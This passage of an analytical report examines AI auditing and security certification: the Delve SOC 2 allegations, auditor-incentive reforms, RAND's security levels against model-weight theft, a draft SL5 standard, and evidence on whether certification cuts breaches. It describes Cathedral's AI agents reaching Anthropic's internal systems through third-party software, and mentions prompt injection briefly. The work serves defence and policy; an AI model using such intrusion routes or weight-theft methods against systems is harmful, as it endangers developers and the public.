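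SOC 2 reports come under a different system. The accountants who sign them must be independent, design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. Other accountants periodically review a sample of each firm's work under a programme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

### The Delve affair

In March 2026 a public dispute over Delve, an American start-up, raised doubts about whether such rules work. Delve's software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. The company promised to do this in days instead of months, and investors had valued it at $300 million. In December 2025 an anonymous e-mail told several hundred of its customers that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to anyone on the internet.

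On 19 March, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of those customers published an analysis of the files, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). DeepDelver counted 575 files, of which 494 were draft SOC 2 reports and 81 were ISO/IEC 27001 registration forms. Because the 81 forms were not certificates, the detailed allegations concern SOC 2. DeepDelver alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, gave customers invented evidence such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and used audit firms that signed without checking.

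The main evidence is how similar the drafts are. One sentence about security software appears in 493 of the 494. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had filled in the description of its company. In all 259 drafts of Type 2 reports, which cover a period of operation, the auditor could not test the same four controls because the relevant events, such as losing a customer, had not occurred during the period.

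Delve denied the allegations. According to TechInformed, the company replied on 20 March that it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Four days after its first reply, Delve offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. In a later statement reproduced by Infinity Compliance, the company wrote, "We have never signed an audit report".

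| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | What is publicly established |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before they saw any evidence | Independent auditors issue all final reports; the wording comes from standard templates | Delve's chief executive confirmed that links to draft reports had been public. There appears to be no finding on who wrote the final conclusions |
| Delve supplied invented evidence | In December the chief executive assured customers that they were compliant and their reports valid | There appears to be no finding |
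| Nearly all customers went to two firms that signed without checking | Customers can choose an auditor from Delve's network or bring their own | There appears to be no published decision against either firm |

Templates could explain much of the shared wording, since many companies use the same cloud services and controls, and an auditor may reasonably describe the same test in the same words. Templates explain identical results less well. The spreadsheet also contained test entries, so suppose only 200 of the 259 Type 2 files belong to real companies, and each company had a 5 per cent chance of losing a customer during the period. If the companies were independent, the chance that none of them lost a customer would be 0.95^200, or about 1 in 29,000.

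But these were drafts, so the auditors might have tested the controls and corrected the text before signing. DeepDelver compared some final reports with their drafts and found that only the signature differed. The auditors' working papers would show whether anyone ran the tests, but nobody has published them. DeepDelver is also an unhappy former customer whom nobody can question in public.

By early December 2026, no court, accreditation body or official investigator appears to have published a finding on the allegations. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, dropped it (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026), and several well-known customers announced that they were moving to competitors. These were business decisions made without a public inquiry. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* treats the fraud as proven,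 but the class action it describes is against Mercor, a data supplier to AI developers, not Delve, and the complaint alleges weak security without establishing it.

The accounting profession has responded to the general problem without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a firm whose engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests is not meeting professional standards. The AICPA now warns reviewers that looking at a single file is often insufficient. If they see signs of risk, such as implausibly short timelines, they may compare about five engagements from different partners. This check is inexpensive, and it is sensible because a copied report can look normal on its own. Accreditation bodies could do the same with ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

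LiteLLM, a certified AI supplier among Delve's customers, was later compromised. It makes software that lets programs use models from many developers. Its website advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certification, and *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* (Apostol) reports that it had obtained both through Delve. In March 2026, attackers put malware that steals login details into LiteLLM's package. PyPI (2026), the public repository that distributes the package, confirmed the attack in an incident report.

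None of this shows that LiteLLM's credentials were false or that an honest audit would have prevented the attack. The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security tool from another supplier. PyPI lists insecure release procedures among the weaknesses such attackers exploit, and a competent auditor could have examined LiteLLM's procedures. But SolarWinds also held both credentials when attackers compromised its software, and nobody has accused its auditors of copying their conclusions.

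The affair also exposes a gap in the usual independence rules. Auditors in other fields must often keep each client below 10 or 15 per cent of their total fees. If a compliance platform sends an audit firm 300 small clients, none of them comes near that limit, yet the firm depends almost entirely on the platform. A rule for AI auditors should therefore also count the combined fees from all clients referred by the same source.

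The audited company can't always be expected to complain either. DeepDelver admits that the author's employer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet while it was winning contracts. The trouble started when some large customers asked to see the penetration test behind the claims. If the certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

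### A trial with environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different incentives make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there have to commission a yearly environmental audit, and they used to choose and pay the auditor themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The state's pollution regulator approved the design and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

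The researchers chose about half of the plants at random, assigned each one a random auditor, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat measurements put the share at 59 per cent. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings between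 plants, and those that polluted most made the largest cuts.

This is strong evidence that payment by the audited firm can corrupt audits, and that reform can reduce the harm as well as improve the reports. But each plant in the new system received all the changes at once, so the trial does not show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements would achieve alone. In the invented example, repeat checks that exposed one lenient decision in 10 instead of one in 100 would raise the cost of leniency from 5,000 to 50,000 euros, even if the client still paid the auditor. That suggests the checks matter a lot, though the calculation rests on invented figures and not on the trial's results.

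How far the results apply to AI depends on what the auditor checks. An engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions a week later and expect a similar reading. A second auditor can likewise check whether the shopping assistant's login opens another shopper's orders, whether a hash matches, or whether the firm tested a release in May. Attack tests are harder to verify by repeating them. If the second auditor breaks an assistant that the first did not, the first may have been dishonest, lazy, unlucky or less skilled, and cutting their pay without knowing which would be unfair.

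Gujarat also had a regulator that could make plants accept the auditor it sent. No one can make a firm accept a randomly assigned certifier for a voluntary certificate, because the firm can choose a competing scheme or go uncertified. An accreditation body could still require random repeat checks of every certifier it supervises, and a large buyer could assign auditors to all its suppliers.

Random assignment also requires auditors who are interchangeable. Those who do ordinary ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 audits are probably interchangeable enough, but few people can audit frontier developers, and their specialties differ. A lottery might send an expert on biological weapons to examine how a company protects its model weights.

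### Supervisors, specialists and separate pay

Brundage and colleagues want a body to supervise the auditors of frontier developers, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. To stop the industry or one government from capturing the body, they propose several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, with more than one government involved in appointing board members.

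The PCAOB's inspections for 2025 found significantly fewer audits without sufficient evidence than its inspections for 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy. This is encouraging, but the drop could reflect either better auditing or more lenient inspections. Even so, the inspections provide more information than is available about AI audits, which no one inspects in the same way.

Accrediting auditors by specialty addresses competence. Under the proposal, every auditor would first show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in fields such as information security, biosecurity or the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let university researchers help and learn the job. A lead auditor would assemble the team and be responsible for the whole result. This approach would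 also suit the shopping assistant. A management-system auditor could examine the procedures while a prompt-injection specialist spent two days attacking the product.

The proposal also includes cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. Strict versions would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier AI, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a developer work on a narrow technical question under someone else's lead. Shares raise a similar problem, because many experts hold equity in frontier developers and may be unable to sell it quickly if the company is not publicly traded. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

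The usual limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client hardly work in such a small industry. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in September's White House accord, and charged each the same, would earn 16.7 per cent of its income from each, which exceeds a 15 per cent limit. The paper concedes that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with other kinds of clients.

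Central payment would go further, because the auditor would no longer depend on the client for its fee. The money could come from a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, insurers, or large customers that use the models. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these yet because they find little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, however, each company hires its own auditor.

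A central fund would not remove the pressure auditors face because developers control access to their next models. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has drafted standard terms called AEF-1, which require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbid pay that depends on the results. But even under perfect terms, an evaluator can still fear that the developer will not invite it back. Only requiring developers to admit auditors would remove this pressure completely.

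### Insurers as a check on auditors

Brundage and colleagues consider insurers a natural choice to hire the auditors, because insurers have to pay the claims when an audit misses a serious fault. Two of the paper's co-authors have an interest in this remedy because they work for the company behind AIUC-1, which also arranges insurance.

Pressure from insurers should work best where losses are frequent and moderate. If shopping assistants regularly pay out fraudulent refunds, an insurer will soon notice that one certifier's clients make more claims than another's. It can then charge those clients more or refuse that certifier's reports, which would make lenient audits expensive for the firms that seek them.

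The theft of a frontier model's weights may never have happened to any of the insurer's clients, in which case the insurer has no claims to compare. And if a theft could cause 500 million euros of damage but the policy pays at most 5 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other 495 million. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect insurance to help mainly with the ordinary risks of using AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

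Insurers can also protect themselves without improving audits, by excluding AI-related harm from their policies. Some have begun to do this, and an insurer that excludes a risk no longer has a stake in whether the auditor assessed it correctly. The authors therefore want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers.

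### How many people can do this work

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that outside organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees assessing frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 and Apollo Research had 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported more than 100 technical staff. These rough figures come from public sources, and the organisations may have grown since.

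A few hundred people could in theory be enough to audit a handful of developers. METR sent six people to Anthropic, and teams of that size at all six companies in the White House accord would need only 36 people. But METR alone could staff at most eight such teams, even if all 50 employees did only audits. Each audit also needs several specialties, and excluding experts who own shares in a developer or recently worked there leaves fewer to choose from. The authors think the field could probably provide audits at the lower assurance levels for all frontier developers, but not at the highest.

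There is a shortage of people who can assess the protection of model weights or a model's resistance to attack. Conventional security auditors are much easier to find, since penetration testing and SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits are established businesses.

Certifying ordinary companies takes far more auditors, though the skills they need are less rare. If a tenth of the organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate also wanted one for ISO/IEC 42001, and each audit took 11.4 days, like that of the firm with the shopping assistant, the audits would take about 110,000 auditor days. That is a full year's work for 550 auditors, at 200 working days each, before any surveillance visits. Certifiers could train many of their existing staff for this, but a short course will not teach a quality management specialist to notice that an assistant has too many permissions.

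From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". Auditors must have demonstrated competence and no shared financial interest with the developer, but the law contains no licence or examination. The large accounting firms know how to audit a company against written criteria but lack experience with frontier models. The specialised evaluators understand the models but mostly test them rather than audit companies, and many have research relationships with the developers.

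The two authors run a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a new profession. They also go a little too far in treating research relationships as forbidden by law. By their own account, the law forbids a shared financial interest, which joint research need not involve. Still, they are right that neither group can do the whole job today, and a partnership between an accounting firm and an evaluator is the obvious way to start.

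If a legal deadline for audits arrives before there are enough good auditors, the careful ones will have to turn clients away, and those clients will still need someone to sign off. Brundage and colleagues warn that excess demand encourages auditors to cut corners. They therefore want regular public figures on how many audits the field can do at a given quality, so legislators can set deadlines that auditors can meet.

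## Can one baseline serve both ordinary firms and frontier developers?

Even a skilled and independent auditor has to know which attacker a company is supposed to stop. Every baseline assumes one, stated or not. The firm with the shopping assistant mostly has to worry about fraudsters and hackers who try thousands of companies and break into the careless ones. The developer whose model it rents may also have to worry about a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights. A baseline written to stop fraudsters would leave the weights exposed, while one written to stop an intelligence service would require a firm with 40 employees to take measures, such as building guarded rooms, that are excessive for protecting refund requests.

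### RAND's five security levels

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. It sets out five security levels (SLs), each for a stronger class of attacker than the last. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and senior people at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff or breaking in with weapons, and worked with the experts to estimate how feasible each was for each class of attacker. A countermeasure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks, and all higher levels include it too.

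| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, minimal permissions, internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; outside security reviews; rewards for people who report flaws |
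| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people; a programme against insider threats; constant penetration testing |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage for the weights; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; no other devices nearby |

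SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions.

SL2 is mostly good ordinary practice, applied without gaps. It does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 covers them, so it restricts what the company's own engineers can do with the weights.

The hardware limit at SL4 works because weights are so large. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and its server can send out only 100 kilobytes a second. A thief would need 20 million seconds, or about 230 days, to copy it, which gives the security team a good chance to notice.

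RAND defines each level as a system that can "likely" stop operations of a certain kind, so meeting a level does not guarantee that every such operation will fail. Suppose a system has a 98 per cent chance of stopping each operation and faces 50 independent operations in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. An auditor who certified a level would therefore have to address the number of attempts as well as the attackers' skill.

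The experts also agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can do. A certifier could probably defend a list of SL2 measures against most objections, but a list for SL4 or SL5 would be harder to defend because some of the attackers' methods are secret. RAND presents its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so no company can obtain a certificate against them. The lists also cover only the theft of weights, so a developer could meet every measure at SL5 and still sell a model that obeys instructions hidden in an e-mail.

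### From levels to a draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from frontier developers, has begun to turn the top level into a standard. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), compares the attacker to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge and who spend years on the operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Developers would keep their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in separate enclaves within that network, each in a single building and running only approved code. Staff would undergo deep background checks, and two people would have to authorise any critical operation.

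The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help, and that software may never reliably detect poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. The AI chips now on sale fall short of the requirements.

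The draft would pose a further problem for a certifier. It specifies the attacker to defend against, but the developer decides which models need SL5 protection, and the developer's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the buildings.

According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the group is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from the American think tank IFP, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

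RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends RAND's method to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It lists 44 methods of attack and proposes five "insight security levels", again matched to five classes of attacker. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Limiting outgoing data may delay the theft of a model for months, but an engineer can pass on some insights in a brief conversation.

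### What developers say about their own level

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers have publicly promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments.

Under Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company's "ASL-3" security standard should stop attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This is close to SL3 and does not cover a state that develops a new attack specifically to target Anthropic. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The review criticises the policy for containing no measurable threshold, which is what an auditor would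 most need.

A commitment does not show that security measures are in place, and even basic ones may be missing in places. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, although this is becoming less common. A developer that allowed this would fall short of SL2, however well it guarded its data centres.

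According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was leading at the time. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable intruders usually go undetected for years.

### When most of the harm falls on others

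A developer that knows exactly which attackers it faces may still decide not to stop them. Suppose a control costs 100 million euros and cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points. A theft would cost the firm 50 million euros and everyone else 5 billion. The expected savings are:

For the firm: 0.05 × 50 million = 2.5 million euros

For others: 0.05 × 5 billion = 250 million euros

The control is worth two and a half times its price to society, but the firm would spend 100 million euros to save itself 2.5 million. A firm that considered only its own losses would buy the control only if a theft would cost it at least 2 billion euros, since 5 per cent of 2 billion is 100 million. The largest developers might well lose that much and so buy the control, but a smaller developer with an equally dangerous model might not.

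The figures are invented, but there is good reason to expect much of the harm to fall on outsiders. After a theft, the firm still has its own copy of the model. *AI Security Priorities* points out that the thief could strip out the safeguards and distribute the model widely, and has no customers or reputation to lose.

Under ISO/IEC 27001, the firm could write this calculation down, accept the risk and pass its audit. RAND sees the same weakness in general security frameworks, which increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements. That is reasonable when an organisation is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but much less so when its security affects society.

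The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this problem because it covers harm to society. The 5 billion should at least appear in the firm's records, where managers and auditors will see it, and that could change the decision. If the firm counted other people's losses at 39 per cent of their value, the control would just pay for itself, because 2.5 + 0.39 × 250 = 100.

But the standard lets the firm set that weight. A firm could record the harm to outsiders in full, give it a weight of 5 per cent and decline the control. It might also assess only how customers use its model and overlook what a thief could do with a copy. A good auditor would question that omission but could not overrule the weighting, and the people a theft would harm have no part in the decision.

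A baseline that specifies the attacker takes this choice away from the firm. The firm must be able to stop a criminal syndicate, for instance, whether or not that pays. The committee that writes the baseline must then weigh the costs, and it can also misjudge them. If a theft would cost others only 500 million euros, the same control would save 27.5 million in total, and a rule requiring it would waste most of the money spent on it.

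### The intrusion at Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was testing under a programme in which Anthropic lets outside researchers look for flaws and report them (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT.

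| Reached | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers | Model weights |
| Slack messages, some about advanced models | Source code |
| Business contacts of customers and partners, basic user account records | Customers' conversations with Claude |

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Cathedral replies that it kept its data access to a minimum. Anthropic also told the Washington Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked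 Anthropic in Just Hours*).

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the newspaper. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He considered outside applications that connect to a company's systems a difficult risk for everyone, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

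The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Anthropic announced in January 2025 was probably still valid, but it concerns how the company manages AI, so a flaw in human resources software does not contradict it. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would be more relevant, but only if its scope included the systems that Cathedral entered. Published accounts of the intrusion do not mention any certificates.

Like the SolarWinds breach, this is a single case and therefore weak evidence about certification in general. It is also not enough to place Anthropic on RAND's scale. It is mildly encouraging that Cathedral did not reach the weights and had spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. But an intelligence service could keep trying for years and would not stop to report what it found.

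The intrusion does show that a frontier developer needs the same basic precautions as everyone else. RAND already includes a review of suppliers' security at SL2. The Slack messages matter too, because internal discussions of advanced models are one way algorithmic insights leak, even when nobody touches the weights. An earlier incident, in April, was apparently even simpler. Users reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had described as too dangerous to release, by guessing its location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*).

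AI agents also blur the distinctions between classes of attacker. Cathedral was only months old, but it had raised $160 million, so it was not a group of amateurs. Yildirim describes a lone hacker who reportedly used AI agents to target more than 1,200 business websites within several weeks and broke into more than 100. RAND based its estimates on what each class of attacker could do in 2024, and warned that some might change substantially. A baseline tied to "criminal syndicates" may therefore need stronger controls every year or so, even if its wording stays the same.

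### Tiers, separate standards or sector profiles

Standards bodies could write one baseline for everyone and add tiers for companies with more to protect. RAND's levels work this way, with each level including the previous ones. So does the SL5 draft, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue so that organisations already using the catalogue could see what was new. The shopping firm would meet the basic tier, and its model supplier would meet that tier and add protection for the weights.

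The tiers should probably apply to individual assets rather than whole companies. A developer does not need SL5 for harmless office information, and nobody needs to guard copies of a model that anyone can download. But an auditor would have to check how systems connect, since a human resources tool may give access to a channel where researchers discuss the next model.

The main difficulty is deciding who assigns the tier. If developers choose their own, the firm in the worked example will choose the tier without the 100 million euro control. A regulator or standards body could base tiers on tests for dangerous capabilities. However, such tests can miss capabilities, and a developer that wanted a lower tier would have little reason to test thoroughly.

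Separate standards would be easier to write. Specialists could draft one for frontier developers, revise it quickly and keep some details confidential, while the general standard stayed short enough for a small firm to read. But a supplier of human resources software would follow the general standard even if an attacker could use its product to break into a frontier developer. RAND addresses this at SL3 by expecting suppliers' security to match the organisation's own. Two separate standards would need a rule that applies the stricter requirements to such suppliers, which would make them similar to a single standard with tiers.

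Sector profiles adapt a common standard to an industry, much as NIST adapts its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. They can account for differences in data and working practices. For example, a hospital's AI assistant handles medical records and must work at night, while a shop's assistant handles refunds. But retail and health care profiles would both leave out the developer whose model the shop and the hospital share. Profiles are therefore useful additions for companies that deploy AI, but they do not solve the problem of securing frontier model weights.

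### Whether to have a common floor at all

The best argument for a common baseline is that strong attackers use weak attackers' methods whenever these still work. Of the 38 ways to steal model weights that RAND lists, the experts judged only eight feasible for states but probably out of reach for criminals and insiders. A developer that defends against those eight but neglects its passwords has wasted its money. Most measures up to SL2 are ordinary good practice, so many firms can afford them and ordinary security auditors can check them. The few specialists would then be free to examine how developers protect their weights.

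Opponents can reply that ordinary firms and frontier developers face different threats, not just different levels of the same threat. The shopping firm has no weights to lose, and its main worry is prompt injection, which RAND largely leaves out because it is rarely used to steal weights. A baseline that covered both companies' worries in detail would burden each with requirements meant for the other. RAND also concedes that a very prescriptive framework can lead an organisation to focus on a fixed list instead of its own needs. This problem would be most noticeable at a small firm with one security engineer.

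This is a good argument against a long list of baseline requirements, but not against a short one. Both companies need multi-factor authentication, minimal permissions, timely software updates and some control over their suppliers. Requirements for securing model weights could apply only to companies that hold weights worth protecting, and requirements for prompt injection only to products that read text from untrusted sources.

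Opponents also worry, with more reason, that if a frontier developer and a small shop supplier can display the same certificate, buyers and politicians may assume that the developer's weights are safe from a foreign state when an auditor has only checked that its staff use good passwords. A common baseline would therefore need certificates that state which kinds of attacker the assessment covered. One might read "Meets the requirements for stopping opportunistic professional attackers; not assessed against insiders or states." That wording would be awkward on a company's website, but a minister who read it would know to ask about insiders and states.

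## Does security certification reduce incidents?

Buyers mainly want to know whether certified companies suffer fewer successful attacks. Although ISO/IEC 27001 has existed since 2005, few researchers have counted breaches. There is good evidence that certain technical controls stop common attacks, and some evidence that firms with a certificate for those controls make fewer insurance claims. It is much less clear whether they make fewer claims because of the certificate itself.

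### How a useless certificate can look effective

Suppose 80 per cent of certified firms are careful about security, but only 40 per cent of uncertified ones are. Each year, a careful firm has a 1 per cent chance of a breach and a careless firm a 4 per cent chance, with or without a certificate. The expected breach rates are:

Certified firms: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 per cent

Uncertified firms: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 per cent

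Certification does not itself reduce breaches. Certified firms have 43 per cent fewer breaches because of a selection effect, since careful firms are more likely to get certified.

A small shop choosing between two suppliers can still use such a certificate, because the certified supplier is less likely to be breached. But a government would not reduce breaches by promoting it. If half of all firms were certified and the government made the other half follow, the breach rate among certified firms would rise to the overall average of 2.2 per cent, and the certificate would no longer help the shop choose.

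Incidents can also lead firms to improve their security, which distorts comparisons in the opposite direction. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) tracks whether medium and large businesses and high-income charities have five basic controls in place over several years. Organisations that reported no incident at their first interview gained the full set at 1.1 times the rate they lost it. For those that had suffered an incident with consequences, such as lost files or staff time, the ratio was 2.5. At the next interview, 57 per cent of this second group reported an incident with consequences, compared with 16 per cent of the first. A study that ignored earlier incidents could therefore find more incidents at firms with good controls and wrongly suggest that the controls don't work.

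### ISO/IEC 27001 and the stock market

Much of the research on ISO/IEC 27001 measures financial outcomes instead of breaches. In an event study, researchers check whether a company's share price moves unusually when the company announces its certification. A rise might mean that investors expect fewer breaches, or that they expect the company to win customers who insist on certification.

Studies of the financial effects of certification have had mixed results. *An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System* (2011), a dissertation, found no market reaction to certification, and no difference in how investors reacted to breaches at certified and uncertified companies. *The impact of ISO27001 on organizations’ market value* (Yang, 2012) found no significant effect on share prices or return on assets. However, only 23 of the 456 certified Taiwanese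 organisations it started with were suitable listed firms, so only a large effect would have been visible. Other event studies have found positive market reactions.

Another Taiwanese thesis, *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance*, also found no financial benefit. One of its explanations is that most certificates cover only part of the organisation, which investors may see as a half-hearted commitment. Partial coverage would also limit any effect on breaches, since certifying one department does little to protect the others.

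Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed 125 organisations about their motives for using the standard, its effects and the obstacles they met. The answers help explain why firms seek certification, but they may overstate its benefits, because managers who have spent a year getting certified can be reluctant to say it achieved little.

Pandey's student thesis comes closer to the question by comparing certified and uncertified organisations among 40 major data breaches. However, a sample of breaches alone cannot give a breach rate. Ten certified organisations among the 40, for example, would count against the standard if a tenth of comparable organisations were certified, but in its favour if half were. None of these studies tracked breaches at certified firms and similar uncertified ones over the same period.

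### Cyber Essentials and its insurance claims

The British scheme Cyber Essentials, launched in 2014, has a narrower aim than ISO/IEC 27001. It is meant to stop common internet attacks that require little skill. Every certified organisation needs the same five kinds of control: firewalls, secure configuration, restricted user access, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, the organisation assesses itself and a certifier reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, outsiders also test a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year.

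Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) summarises two earlier studies of the scheme's controls by Such and colleagues. In 2015, they analysed 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls mitigated 99 per cent, and none were mitigated without them. In 2019, they looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms and found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 69 per cent of these and partly mitigated another 29 per cent. This is good evidence that the controls work where firms apply them, but it does not show how many certified firms keep applying them all year or how often attackers find another way in.

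Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate for its evaluation. It asked for opinions instead of measuring successful attacks, because such attacks may be infrequent and organisations may not want to disclose them. Among the certificate holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is weak evidence of protection.

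Cyber Essentials certificate holders also rated how fully they would have adopted each kind of control without the scheme. The averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If these ratings are accurate, certification added little, but the evaluators suspect that some organisations overestimated what they would have done. One large business told the evaluators that, without Cyber Essentials, nobody would have been monitoring its 500 to 600 machines that were near the end of their life.

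Of 53 organisations certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, about 22 (42 per cent) said they met only some of the five technical requirements of Cyber Essentials. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect, since ISO/IEC 27001 lets each organisation choose its own controls.

Insurance claims provide the most striking evidence. Pye Tait Consulting cites an official estimate for 2022 that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a blog post by Anne W for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a newer figure of 92 per cent. In a speech published by the UK government in October 2024, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, presented the 92 per cent figure as proof that the scheme works.

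A difference of 92 per cent would be hard to explain by selection alone. In the invented example, selection could produce a gap of at most 75 per cent, and only if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified one careless. For the gap to reach 92 per cent if the certificate had no effect, careless firms would need to be at least 12.5 times as likely to make a claim as careful ones. That is possible if "careful" means having controls that work, but then the controls reduce the claims, and the certificate only identifies the firms that have them.

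The figure also comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification, and Anne W does not say how many policies it compared or whether it allowed for the firms' size and industry. Insurance claims are an imperfect measure of incidents. A firm that got free insurance with its certificate may forget it is insured and not claim, while a firm that bought a policy may have done so because it expected trouble. Both would widen the gap in claims between the two groups. The insurer could settle much of this by publishing its method and counts.

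Even if certification greatly reduced incidents, few organisations would have benefited so far. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1 per cent of those eligible.

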